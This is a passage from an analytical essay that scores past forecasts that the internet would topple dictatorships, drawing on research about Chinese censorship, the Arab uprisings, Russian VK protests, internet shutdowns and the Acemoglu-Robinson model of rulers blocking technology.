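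Clinton (2000), in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, described a dictator's dilemma about trade. If China's leaders opened the economy to competition, they risked unemployment, unrest and "greater demands for freedom". If they kept it closed, they would not attract the investment a modern economy needs, which could destabilise the country even more. Shultz had left the Soviet leaders' choice open, but Clinton said that China had already "chosen reform, despite the risks".

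Late in the speech, Clinton said that the number of "Internet addresses" in China had risen from 2 million to 9 million in a year and would probably pass 20 million by the end of 2000. He conceded that Beijing was trying to crack down on the internet. The audience laughed when he said "Good luck!" and compared the effort to nailing Jell-O to the wall.

Clinton argued that economic change would weaken the Chinese government's control over its citizens. Most city dwellers had once worked for the state, lived in its housing and sent their children to schools that their workplaces ran. As state firms shrank and people left them, he said, the government would have "fewer instruments" with which to control their lives, and those who had gained some economic freedom would demand a greater say. He expected the internet to speed this up, predicting that "liberty will spread by cell phone and cable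 modem".

Clinton said in the speech that WTO membership would not create a free society overnight or guarantee political reform. But he also said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand", and he argued that the crackdown only proved how much the internet threatened the status quo. Little could count against this forecast, since he could treat either looser or tighter controls as support for it. He was also trying to win support for a bill, and the hopeful forecast made that easier.

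Ten weeks later, with the House of Representatives about to vote, Clinton (2000) said in *Remarks on Permanent Normal Trade Relations With China* that China had gone "from 2 million to 9 million to 20 million Internet users" in three years. In March he had forecast 20 million for the end of the year, but by May he was describing that figure as already reached. Murdoch also spoke in favour of good relations with China the day before the House approved the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Murdoch Caters to His Overseas Customers by Customizing His Product*.

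Other prominent Americans, including the columnist Thomas Friedman, shared Clinton's optimism. In *The mistake of the century* (Yglesias, 2025), Yglesias recalls a college course that Friedman taught around that time with the academics Michael Sandel and Stanley Hoffmann. Friedman expected China to become democratic whether its economy did well or badly, because he thought disappointing growth would weaken the party's hold and strong growth would bring China into a liberal and democratic culture. Sandel and Hoffmann were sceptical, but mostly about inequality and about whether America would accept global rules. On Yglesias's account, hardly anyone considered that China might grow rich and stay authoritarian.

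### The sceptics of 2003

Shanthi Kalathil and Taylor Boas spent three years at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace studying the internet in eight authoritarian or semi-authoritarian countries. They opened their book, *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* (2003), with Reagan's line about the microchip. They objected that people who believed in the internet's power rarely explained how it would bring a government down, and usually relied on a few stories of online protest while ignoring what governments, businesses and loyal citizens were doing on the same network. Kalathil and Boas also wrote that no statistical study of the question had produced convincing evidence of causation.

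Chinese censorship faced plenty of challenges. In February 2001 an explosion killed children at a school in Jiangxi province, and the government blamed a lone madman. Internet users replied that the school had been making its pupils assemble firecrackers. Censors deleted many of the comments and closed chat rooms, but the argument spread across the country until Zhu Rongji, the prime minister, publicly apologised for the government's handling of the disaster.

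Yet Kalathil and Boas concluded that the state was, for the time being, successfully shaping the internet's effect on Chinese politics. Most users censored themselves and spent their time on games and email. The government used the network to supervise its own provincial officials, and party newspapers ran lively forums where readers could vent their nationalism. In the longer term, Kalathil and Boas thought that wider access would probably make the population harder to monitor, and that a crisis might overwhelm the censors.

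### How China built a controlled internet

The party had economic reasons to want the internet. It was laying off millions of workers from state firms, and officials hoped that new industries would employ some of them and spread growth to the poorer west. According to Kalathil and Boas, officials called their programme to put information technology into every part of the economy and the state "informatization". Some still wished for a closed national network, but too many people were already using the global internet. China instead adopted the internet selectively, by combining four measures.

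In 1996 a committee under the State Council, China's cabinet, decided that users and service providers could reach foreign networks only through a second tier of state-controlled networks. Thousands of companies could then sell internet access within China, and businesses could get connected, but all foreign traffic passed through a few gateways where the government could filter it.

China's internet filter, which outsiders call the Great Firewall, can drop traffic to a banned address, give a false answer when a browser looks up a banned site, or cut a connection that contains forbidden words. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, found that it blocked 161 of the world's thousand busiest websites and 9 of the 20 leading news sites. Anyone can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic and sends it through a computer abroad. VPNs cost from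 nothing to about $25 a month, but only around 3 percent of Chinese internet users regularly paid for one. The government shut down some of the cheaper services during the annual session of parliament but left many others alone, presumably because companies needed them.

Domestic websites are responsible for what their users post. Rules from October 2000 required service providers to report on users and banned the spread of politically sensitive material. Websites had to hire censors, whom users nicknamed "cleaning ladies" or "big mamas". By the early 2010s a single site might employ as many as a thousand, according to *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013). Companies that failed to comply could be fined or closed. Holding companies liable moved much of the cost of censorship from the state to the firms, which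 also had the technical skill to do it.

People in China who cannot use Facebook or Twitter can use similar domestic services that obey Chinese rules. King and colleagues list RenRen as a substitute for Facebook and Sina Weibo as one for Twitter. Chen and Yang report that in 2017 all ten of the most visited websites in China were domestic, compared with four in Hong Kong, five in Taiwan and three in South Korea. The trade deal that Clinton had promoted did little to change this. China agreed to let foreigners own up to half of some internet businesses, but it kept its power to block websites and punish companies that ignored the censors.

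In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts, one of King's co-authors, describes how such measures affect the public and divides censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear is the threat of punishment. Kalathil and Boas report that a court sentenced the schoolteacher Jiang Shihua to two years in prison for a post that spoke of overthrowing the Communist Party, and that police swept through more than 60,000 internet cafés in three months of 2001. Friction is anything that makes information slower to load, more expensive or harder to find, such as a poor connection or the need to pay for a VPN. Flooding means publishing so much other material that the unwelcome item gets lost. King and colleagues cite estimates of 250,000 to 300,000 "50 cent party members", people who post on the authorities' behalf.

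Roberts's scheme explains how a leaky system can work. Officials use fear mainly on journalists, activists and company managers, because threatening everyone takes a lot of resources and open threats can draw attention to whatever the government wants to hide. Friction is enough for most other people, because they are busy and have something else to read. Kalathil and Boas noticed that authoritarian governments rarely aimed for a foolproof firewall, whereas Clinton assumed in his joke about Jell-O that control would fail unless it was complete.

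### What the censors delete

King and colleagues showed that Chinese censors left some complaints about the government online. In the first half of 2011 they collected more than 3.6 million posts from 1,382 Chinese blogs and forums before the censors could get to them, then checked each one repeatedly to see whether it had disappeared. The posts covered 85 topics, from the artist and dissident Ai Weiwei to an online video game. King and colleagues analysed a random sample of about 127,000 of them.

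Censors removed about 13 percent of posts on average. They deleted 24 percent of posts on sensitive topics and 16 percent in the least sensitive group, a smaller gap than expected. The big differences in deletion rates appeared when many people suddenly began to discuss the same event. King and colleagues found 87 such bursts and sorted them by cause. For each burst, they took the share of posts that censors deleted and subtracted the share deleted on the same topic at other times.

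| Event behind the burst | Average change in the share of posts deleted |
|---|---|
| Protest or other potential for collective action | Up 27 percentage points |
| Government policy | Down 1 point |
| Other news | Down 4 points |

Censors also heavily deleted pornography and criticism of themselves, but not harsh attacks on leaders and policies, unless the attacks concerned an event that might bring people together. They deleted posts about such events even when the posts praised the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a rumour spread in Zhejiang province that iodised salt protected people against radiation, and shoppers rushed to buy it. Censors deleted the posts, although the rumour had nothing to do with politics. They also removed messages of support for an environmental activist whom the central government backed, probably because he had a record of organising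 people.

The finding helps explain why online complaint did not become the threat forecasters expected. The party could let people complain, learn from the complaints which officials were unpopular, and still stop people from assembling. This got around Wintrobe's version of the dictator's dilemma, in which repression hides public opinion from the ruler. The study missed posts that automatic filters had stopped, opinions people never dared to write, and the effect of arrests. It also describes 2011, and the rules for criticism may have tightened since.

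### Free access for Beijing students

Many forecasters had assumed that Chinese people wanted forbidden information and that only censorship kept them from getting it. Chen and Yang (2019) tested this assumption in an experiment on about 1,800 university students in Beijing from 2015 to 2017. About 330 of the students already used a tool to get past the firewall and were followed separately. Chen and Yang randomly assigned the others to receive a fast, reliable VPN free for 18 months or to carry on as before. They also encouraged some students in each group to read foreign news, first through newsletters about blocked websites and then through four quizzes. Students earned $2.50 for a correct answer, which they could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of The New York Times.

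Of the students given a free VPN without further encouragement, nearly half never used it and fewer than 5 percent used it to read foreign news, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University. Fear does not seem to have been the main reason for this low use. The students knew that the VPN recorded their browsing, yet 77 percent of the men and 62 percent of the women used it at least once to look at pornography.

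With encouragement, the students' average reading time on the Chinese New York Times rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. SCCEI compares this with 12.9 minutes for American subscribers to the newspaper's website. The students kept reading after the payments stopped, and when the free VPN ran out, about 23 percent of those who had started reading foreign news paid to keep their access.

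Reading foreign websites changed the students' views. Compared with students who had no access, they knew more about censored events, expected slower economic growth and reported about 21 percent less trust in the government. They were also 64 percent more likely to plan graduate study abroad. But Chen and Yang found no increase in plans to protest. News also spread little between roommates. When a student learned of a sensitive event from foreign websites, a roommate became only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

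From these results the researchers modeled how information would spread among students. They concluded that the censorship system could survive even if the government allowed far more students free access, but not if somebody also persuaded every student to start reading foreign news. The second conclusion calls for caution because the model leaves out the government's response to such a campaign, and the government would almost certainly respond. Students in Beijing are younger and better educated than most Chinese people, so low demand among them makes low demand elsewhere more likely, but their reactions to foreign news may not be typical.

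Censorship sometimes creates demand for the tools used to evade it. In September 2014, during the protests in Hong Kong, the government suddenly blocked the photo-sharing service Instagram on the mainland. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied social media users' activity before and after the block. According to Chen and Yang's summary, the block increased demand for tools to get past the firewall, and many users who obtained one went on to visit other blocked websites for the first time. The tools they had wanted for Instagram also gave them access to Twitter and Facebook.

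The students in Beijing mostly ignored a free VPN because they did not miss what it offered, whereas Instagram's users knew what they had lost. Slow connections and missing search results rarely provoke a backlash because few people notice them. To avoid a backlash, a government therefore does better to block a foreign service before people depend on it and to have a domestic substitute ready.

### Scores

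China's official survey counted more than 1.1 billion internet users in 2025, about 550 times Clinton's starting figure of 2 million. As of 2026, the firewall still blocks Facebook, YouTube and The New York Times, and the Communist Party still tolerates no opposition.

| Forecast | What happened in China | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Murdoch, 1993: telecommunications threaten totalitarian regimes | The party restricted dishes, vetted channels and stayed in power | Untestable, since a "threat" names no event |
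| Kedzie, 1995: networks promote democracy | Connections multiplied and democracy did not follow | Wrong for China, though one country cannot refute an average |
| Kedzie, 1995: governments that squelch the technology endanger growth | The state censored the network while expanding it, and the economy grew fast | Weak test, since China did not squelch the technology itself |
| Clinton, 2000: over 20 million connections by the end of the year | About 22.5 million users in January 2001 | Right |
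| Clinton, 2000: controlling the internet is like nailing Jell-O to the wall | The controls leaked but worked | Wrong |
| Clinton, 2000: innovation and political empowerment inevitably go together | Innovation came without political empowerment | Wrong so far, with no deadline |
| Kalathil and Boas, 2003: the internet does not necessarily threaten authoritarian rule | The party governs a country that is mostly online | Right |

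Kalathil and Boas give an official count of 33.7 million internet users in January 2002, up 11.2 million from a year before, so the figure for January 2001 was 22.5 million.

Clinton's defenders can point out that he did not promise a free society overnight, but that defence has become less convincing after a quarter of a century. His claim that WTO membership would move China further in the right direction than rejection would is harder to dismiss, though it can't be tested because nobody knows how China would have developed outside the WTO.

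The optimists were right that the internet would give Chinese people a louder voice, as the prime minister's apology over the school explosion showed. They were also right that uncensored news could change minds, as it did among the Beijing students who read it. But they wrongly assumed that most people would look for such news, and that those whose opinions changed would then act together against the government.

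## Social media and the uprisings of 2009 to 2011

The Beijing students who read foreign news came to trust their government less, but they did not plan to protest. Between 2009 and 2011, people in other countries who had found one another online protested, and some of their rulers fell. In April 2009 young Moldovans used text messages and social networks to call a demonstration, and a crowd ended up storming the parliament. In June Iranians marched against a disputed presidential election, and foreign journalists wrote of a "Twitter revolution". Tunisia's president fled in January 2011, and Egypt's resigned four weeks later. These events came closer than any others to confirming the forecast that information technology would topple dictators.

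### Liberation technology and Morozov's objection

The political scientist Larry Diamond named the hopeful view in his 2010 article "Liberation Technology". According to Gunitsky's *Corrupting the Cyber-Commons* (2015), Diamond argued that the internet lets residents of closed societies spread news, expose corruption and mobilise protests.

Clay Shirky, an American writer on the internet, explained how social media might help protesters. A large protest used to need a party, a union or a church to set the time and place, and the police could stop it by arresting the leaders. With phones and social networks, people can agree on a time and place without leaders. Writing in Foreign Affairs in early 2011, Shirky expected the main benefit to come over years or decades, as people who had learned to organise around everyday matters built a civil society that could make political demands. He also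 argued that shutting down a popular platform would hurt business and anger users who had no interest in politics. This was a cautious version of the dictator's dilemma, and Gunitsky quotes him as saying that protesters' use of social media "does not have a single preordained outcome".

Evgeny Morozov replied in *The Net Delusion* (2011) that governments can use the same tools. The secret police once had to follow an activist or beat him to learn who his friends were, and now they could look at his Facebook page. During the Iranian protests, the authorities published photographs of demonstrators online and asked the public to identify them. Propaganda became cheaper too, and online entertainment gave bored young people an alternative to politics. Morozov also thought that Western enthusiasm did harm. The US State Department asked Twitter to postpone maintenance during the Iranian protests,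 which gave suspicious rulers a reason to treat the internet as an American weapon.

Shirky and Morozov agreed that the internet makes communication easier for everyone, but disagreed about who gains more from it. Shirky argued that protesters do because, unlike the state, they were not already organised. Morozov argued that the state gains more because it has money, staff and time, and can keep using what it learns long after a protest ends.

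### Why cheap communication can also prevent a protest

A person who dislikes the government must find out two things before joining a protest: whether enough others feel the same way, and where and when they will meet. Little (2016), in *Communication Technology and Protest*, uses a mathematical model to show that technology affects these two problems differently.

In the simplest version, one citizen decides whether to protest and which tactic to use, such as a time or a meeting place. She gains more from protesting the more unpopular the regime is. Her cost rises with the distance between her tactic and everyone else's, since a person who turns up alone at the wrong square is easy to arrest. If *k* stands for how dangerous protest is in general, and *b* for how precisely she knows what others plan to do, her expected cost is *k* divided by *b*. She therefore protests when

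expected unpopularity of the regime ≥ *k* / *b*

Suppose that *k* is 4 and that she puts the regime's unpopularity at 2. If she has heard only vague rumours, *b* is 1 and the cost of protesting is 4, so she stays at home. If a Facebook page then announces the square and the time, *b* rises to 4 and the cost falls to 1, so she goes, even though her opinion of the government has not changed.

In Little's model, better logistical information almost always raises protest, but making it easier to complain can raise or lower it. Other people's complaints may show a citizen that the regime is more or less popular than she thought, which could deter her if she meant to protest or bring her out if she meant to stay at home. Citizens also know that complaining has become easier, so they treat a given number of complaints as weaker evidence of discontent than before. Little points out that this difference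 fits the way China's censors chose which posts to delete.

Shadmehr and Bernhardt, in *When Can Citizen Communication Hinder Successful Revolution?*, question a different assumption, that citizens know a revolution would improve their lives. In their model, two citizens each have some private information about what would follow the regime. A revolution succeeds only if both revolt, and anyone who revolts alone is punished. Communication helps them act together, but it also lets them share bad news about the alternative. Under a very bad regime, citizens are usually inclined to revolt unless they have strong evidence that the alternative is even worse, and they are more likely to find such evidence when they pool what they know. If the regime is bad enough, this effect outweighs the gain in coordination, and communication makes a successful revolution less likely.

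Shadmehr and Bernhardt illustrate this counterintuitive result with Jordan, where interviewers found that many people did not support a change of regime because they feared that an anti-American government would take over and lose the country American support. The result applies early on, while people are still making up their minds. Once they have decided that the government must go, perhaps because its forces have killed protesters, communication mainly helps them coordinate.

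### Russia's accidental experiment

These theories are hard to test by counting tweets, because an unpopular government produces both angry tweets and protests. Comparing cities by their number of users has a similar flaw, since large cities full of young people tend to have more users and more protests.

Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, used the history of VK, the Russian equivalent of Facebook, to separate the effect of the network from the character of each city. Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006, just after graduating from Saint Petersburg State University. He invited students through a university forum and approved each account himself. The students then drew in friends and relatives at home. A city that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years therefore had more VK users in 2011, while the number sent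 a few years earlier or later made no such difference.

In December 2011 Russians protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. Across 625 cities, a 10 percent increase in users of the social network VK raised the probability of a protest on the first weekend by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent. VK use in 2011 did not predict where people had protested in 1987–1992, 1997–2002 or 2005, before the network existed.

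Three years later, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) corrected the study in *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”*. A coding mistake had misplaced 58 of the cities, which distorted their distances from Moscow and Saint Petersburg. With the correct distances, the original method no longer detected the link between Durov's fellow students and VK use. The researchers argue that this was a technical problem, because the corrected distances to the two cities were nearly identical statistically. Switching to driving distances restored the link and gave estimates of 4.3 points and about 18 percent. The uncertainty is wide, from roughly 1.6 to 11.6 points for the probability of a protest. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, since cities that had sent more students in Durov's years also had more protests in the corrected data.

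VK seems to have increased protest mainly by helping people coordinate, not by turning them against the government. Its political content was on average neutral or favourable to the Kremlin, and cities with more users gave pro-government parties and candidates, if anything, a higher share of the vote. The effect on protest was stronger in larger cities, where strangers have more trouble finding one another, and large cities whose users were divided between VK and Facebook had fewer protests. In almost every city with a protest, activists had set up a VK community for exchanging practical details, according to a summary by Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023), also called *Social media and protest participation*. The protests came three months before Vladimir Putin won the presidential election and took the Russian government by surprise. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova warn that the result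 may not hold elsewhere, because a government that expects protests can prepare.

### Phones, 3G and trust in government

Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei studied mobile phones across Africa from 1998 to 2012, when the networks carried mostly calls and text messages. As they explain in *Liberation Technology*, published by Microeconomic Insights, they matched maps of phone coverage with the locations of protests in news reports and compared small areas within the same country. To rule out that phone companies had built masts in restless places, they also used differences in how often lightning strikes. Frequent lightning damages equipment, so stormy areas got coverage more slowly for reasons unrelated to politics.

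Manacorda and Tesei found that mobile phones increased protest only when the economy was doing badly. When growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per head rose by between 8 and 23 percent more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none, depending on the data source. The effect was larger in undemocratic countries and where the state controlled the media. Survey data suggested that better information and easier coordination each accounted for about half of the effect. Manacorda and Tesei argue that governments allowed phones anyway because rulers weighed the risk of protest against the technology's economic and possibly political gains.

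Faster networks affected opinion as well. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) combined Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017 with data on the spread of 3G, the first mobile network on which people could browse freely and watch videos. In the average region, 39 percent of the population gained access over the decade. That lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent, and raised the share who thought the government corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77 percent. Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, did not change.

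The fall in confidence appeared only in countries that did not censor the internet, even though 3G brought more people online everywhere. The fall was larger where the internet was open but the state controlled newspapers and television. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, confidence rose, presumably because people learned that their officials were more honest than they had thought. A dictator could conclude that he can allow 3G and keep most of his approval by censoring the internet. 3G also hurt elected governments in Europe, where its spread reduced ruling parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points in an average region and helped populists.

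VK was associated with more support for the government in Russia, while 3G was associated with less support for governments globally. Little's model allows for both findings, because the effect of political information depends on what people learn from it. Russians on VK in 2011 were reading mostly harmless material. By 2017 they could watch a YouTube film about the alleged corruption of their prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, which Guriev and colleagues use as one of their cases.

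### From protest to democracy

More protest doesn't necessarily lead to a change of government. Rød and Weidmann (2015), in *Empowering activists or autocrats?*, studied which autocracies expanded the internet during its first two decades and what followed. The regimes most determined to prevent an independent public sphere were more likely to introduce the internet, contrary to forecasts that they would shun it. The internet's spread had no detectable effect on moves towards democracy. Their data mostly predate the Arab uprisings, so they cannot settle what role the internet played there.

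Researchers also disagree about whether internet use makes protest more common. A later book by Weidmann and Rød found that greater internet use makes protests in autocracies less likely to break out but helps sustain and spread those that do, according to a note by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). *From the web to the streets* (2017), an article in the journal Democratization, found that internet use made protests more frequent under authoritarian regimes but not in democracies, where information already flowed freely. The studies agree on a narrower point, that connections help people who have already decided to protest.

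### What happened to the Arab governments

The protests that began in December 2010 led to the fall of rulers in four Arab countries. Of the four, only Tunisia was a democracy a decade later, and it has since stopped being one.

| Country | What happened in 2011 | Position at the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | President Ben Ali fled in January | Democratic until July 2021, when President Saied suspended parliament |
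| Egypt | President Mubarak resigned in February | Authoritarian, after the army removed an elected president in 2013 |
| Libya | Rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi in October, after NATO air strikes | Divided between armed factions, with a planned election postponed |
| Yemen | President Saleh agreed in November to hand over power | Civil war |
| Bahrain | The monarchy crushed the protests with the help of Saudi troops | Monarchy still in power |
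| Syria | President Assad held on as the protests turned into a civil war | Assad still in power (rebels overthrew him in December 2024) |

Internet access is a poor explanation for which rulers fell. The rulers of Libya and Yemen both lost power, although roughly one person in seven or fewer used the internet there in 2010, while Bahrain's king stayed in power with about half the population online. The behaviour of soldiers explains more. Tunisia's army would not save the president, and Egypt's generals eased Mubarak out. The Bahraini monarchy had loyal forces and foreign reinforcements, and Gaddafi lost to rebels backed by NATO air power.

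Social media still mattered to how the protests began. An Egyptian activist whom Little quotes said protesters used Facebook to schedule protests, Twitter to coordinate and YouTube to tell the world. But the political scientist Marc Lynch, whom Gunitsky quotes, found it "surprisingly difficult to demonstrate rigorously" that the new media directly caused any of the outcomes. It is plausible that social media helped protesters gather faster than the police expected, and that other factors then decided who won.

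Shadmehr and Bernhardt report that by the spring of 2013, fewer than 13 percent of Egyptians considered the Arab Spring a victory. Such disappointment also gave people elsewhere bad news about revolution, which in Shadmehr and Bernhardt's model keeps a ruler in office.

### How long dictatorships last

The most quoted figures against the destabilisation forecast come from the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright. Democracy Digest, a blog about democracy promotion, reports their analysis that the typical dictatorship ruled for around ten years between 1946 and 2000 and for nearly 25 years after 2000.

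Protest still remained common. Between 2000 and 2017, 60 percent of dictatorships faced at least one anti-government protest of 50 people or more. Protests unseated ten of the 44 authoritarian regimes that fell in that period, or 23 percent, according to Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*. Another 19 lost power through elections.

The longer lifespans of dictatorships count against the belief that the internet would quickly bring them down, but they are poor evidence that technology keeps dictators in power, because the group of countries changed. Many regimes before 2000 governed newly independent states where coups were frequent, and a group of communist governments collapsed around 1990, so the dictatorships that remained were the more durable ones.

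The average age of dictatorships can rise simply because young ones fall. If five are 5 years old and five are 25, the average is 15. If the five young ones fall, the average rises to 25, although none of the survivors has become more secure. The date of the comparison is also a problem. In many poorer dictatorships few people were online until after 2010, so the internet can have had little to do with those regimes' survival in the 2000s.

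Kendall-Taylor and colleagues have more direct evidence, also reported by Democracy Digest. They found that autocracies that use digital repression face a lower risk of protest than those that do not. This is still a correlation, and governments able to run such systems tend to be rich and well organised, which would make them harder to challenge anyway.

### Shutdowns, surveillance and co-option

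Governments that control access to the internet do not passively accept defeat, according to Good Authority, a political science site. Their bluntest response is to switch the network off. On the night of 27 January 2011, the Egyptian government cut almost all internet access and much of the mobile phone service. Huge crowds came out the next day anyway, and some people may have joined them because they could no longer follow events from home. The government restored the connection after five days, and Mubarak left office nine days later. A shutdown shows everyone that the government is afraid, and it disrupts banks and businesses as well as protesters.

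Surveillance does not have these disadvantages. *How authoritarianism transforms*, a review of research on digital dictatorship, cites 2020 work by Xu Xu finding that more digital surveillance leads to more targeted repression. A ruler who knows which people to arrest has less need to buy the loyalty of everyone else.

Gunitsky's main subject is a third response, in which governments use social media for their own purposes. He describes four ways of doing so.

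- *Counter-mobilisation* is the use of networks to organise the regime's own supporters. Putin said in 2011 that the only way to resist hostile activity online was to use the internet to gather more supporters.
- *Discourse framing* means steering public debate. Hacked emails indicated that Nashi, a Kremlin-sponsored youth group, had paid people to post pro-Putin comments and to "dislike" critical videos on YouTube. In 2013 a newspaper reported a "school for internet trolls" near Saint Petersburg, whose staff had to write about a hundred posts a day.
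- *Preference divulgence* means learning what people really think, which eases Wintrobe's version of the dictator's dilemma.
- *Elite coordination* is the use of citizens' complaints to check on local officials, who would otherwise hide their failures from the capital.

Gunitsky compares social media with rigged elections, which also show a ruler how much support he has, but at greater risk. Since 1946, fifty-one ruling parties in autocracies have lost elections they had rigged. He suggests that if social media can supply the same information more safely, dictators may see less reason to hold elections. This is speculation, and most authoritarian governments still hold them.

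VK, which had helped Russians gather in 2011, was itself co-opted. By 2014 its owners were friendly to the Kremlin. That year Durov, who had sold his shares, lost his post as head of the company and left Russia. He said that the security service had demanded data on Ukrainian protesters and that he had refused.

### Protests and shutdowns in 2025 and 2026

Fifteen years after the Arab uprisings, young people still organise online and governments still cut them off, with very different results. In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and X, because they had not registered with the authorities. Young people already angry about corruption marched on parliament, and police shot dead 19 people in one day. The government lifted the ban that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day. Thousands of people then debated who should replace him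 on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. Nepal is an elected democracy, so the case is little evidence of how long dictators last, but it supports Shirky's point that closing a popular platform brings out people who had stayed away from politics. The effect was much stronger than when China blocked Instagram.

Tanzania's government cut the internet for about five days starting on election day in October 2025, as protests broke out over the exclusion of the main opposition candidates. Security forces fired on the crowds. President Samia Suluhu Hassan took the oath for a new term after officially winning 98 percent of the vote. Uganda also suspended public internet access two days before its January 2026 election, which Yoweri Museveni, president since 1986, won again.

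Protests over the collapse of Iran's currency began in late December 2025 and spread across the country. On 8 January 2026 the government cut almost all connections with the outside world. Security forces killed thousands of people, and the street protests largely subsided within weeks. The blackout made it harder for protesters to coordinate and for anyone abroad to see the killing.

Governments shut down the internet when they are also most willing to shoot protesters, so these cases do not show that shutdowns work. Mubarak's shutdown failed when his generals abandoned him, while the Tanzanian and Iranian forces obeyed. In Madagascar, young people organised protests largely online in the autumn of 2025, and the president lost power that October after an elite army unit joined them.

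### Scores

| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond, 2010: the internet can help people in closed societies to mobilise | Connections increased protest in Russia in 2011 and in Africa during downturns | Right about protest |
| Shirky, 2011: social media will strengthen civil society over years or decades, and so help democracy | No general move towards democracy after fifteen years | Untestable without a deadline, and unconfirmed so far |
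| Popular commentary, 2011: "Facebook revolutions" will bring democracy to the Arab world | Only Tunisia became a democracy, until 2021 | Wrong |
| Morozov, 2011: governments will use the internet for surveillance and propaganda | Many did, including Russia's and Iran's | Right |

Most of the protests did not bring down a government. Protests unseated ten regimes between 2000 and 2017, which is too many to dismiss, but nobody has shown how many of those regimes would have survived without the internet.

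## States that did refuse a technology

After the uprisings of 2011, any ruler could see a reason to keep the internet out. Some governments had already kept out technologies they feared, or delayed them for decades, and forecasters who expected this were right, at least for a while. It is easier to judge a refusal with some idea of which rulers gain from refusing.

### A ruler's reasons to block

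A business may resist an invention that destroys its profits, but it is more puzzling when a ruler does, because he can tax the richer economy that the invention creates. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, explain that a ruler collects those taxes only while he holds power, and that new technology can make him easier to replace. They call this the political replacement effect. The technology may enrich his rivals, as industry enriched the middle classes of nineteenth-century Europe. It may also stir up unrest in unexpected places, so that he has to spread his soldiers across the country instead of concentrating them in a few troublesome regions.

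In their model a ruler either admits or blocks a technology that would multiply output by α, a number greater than 1. Citizens then decide whether to keep him. He takes a fixed share of output in tax for as long as he stays and gets nothing afterwards. If *p* is his chance of staying in power when he admits the technology and *q* his chance when he blocks it, he blocks when

*q* > α × *p*

Both chances depend on how hard he is to replace. Acemoglu and Robinson write μ for the advantage he has over a challenger when the technology comes in, and γ for how many times larger that advantage is if nothing changes:

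*p* = ½ + μ

*q* = ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

A result above 1 is treated as certainty, and a result below 0 is treated as no chance. The last term lowers *q* because citizens who missed a gain of α − 1 have a reason to prefer a challenger who would introduce the technology.

Suppose that a railway would raise output by 10 percent, so α is 1.1, and that γ is 2. Three rulers who differ only in μ then choose as follows.

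| Ruler | μ | Chance of staying if he admits the railway (*p*) | Chance if he blocks it (*q*) | α × *p* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | Admits |
| Half secure | 0.25 | 75% | 90% | 0.825 | Blocks |
| Secure | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | Admits |

The exposed ruler has no advantage for the railway to erode, and blocking it would only anger people who can easily remove him. The secure ruler will stay in power whatever he does, so he admits the railway and collects the extra tax. Only the half-secure ruler has an advantage and a real chance of losing it. Admitting the railway would raise his revenue by 10 percent but reduce his safety by 15 points. With these numbers, rulers whose μ lies between about 0.17 and 0.41 block the railway, and all others admit it.

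The size of the gain matters too. As long as neither chance reaches 0 or 1, a ruler blocks when

γ > α + 3(α − 1) / 2μ

For the half-secure ruler, the right-hand side is 1.7, which is less than 2, so he blocks the railway. He would allow it if it raised output by more than about 14 percent. Acemoglu and Robinson also show that blocking becomes more attractive when a ruler has a large income that the technology would not increase, such as rents from estates worked by serfs. It becomes less attractive when the workforce is well educated, because the technology then produces more.

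A foreign threat makes blocking a technology riskier, because a backward country is easier to conquer. Suppose the half-secure ruler learns that a neighbour may invade, and that his chance of escaping conquest is 88 percent with the railway and 80 percent without it. Admitting the railway is now worth 0.825 × 0.88, or 0.726, and blocking it is worth 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, so he builds it by a narrow margin. Acemoglu and Robinson's example is Japan, whose rulers virtually prohibited overseas trade until an American fleet sailed into Tokyo Bay in 1853. Japan then industrialised within a few decades.

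Real rulers have more than the two options in the model. Japan's new leaders left much of industry to a few wealthy families close to the government, and adopted a constitution that kept power with a small elite. Selective adoption of this kind raises *p*, the ruler's chance of staying in power. If the half-secure ruler made every railway passenger apply to the police for a permit, and this raised his chance of staying from 75 to 82 percent, α × *p* would be 0.902. This is slightly more than 0.9, so he would admit the railway without any threat of invasion.

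### Railways in Austria and Russia

Acemoglu and Robinson's main examples of states that blocked new technology are the Habsburg Empire and Russia. They call their historical interpretations speculative, and they built their model with these countries in mind, so its fit to them is weak evidence for it. Arslanov (2016) finds a systematic bias in how they interpret historical cases in their work on institutions and growth. On railways, at least, the record is more mixed than they suggest.

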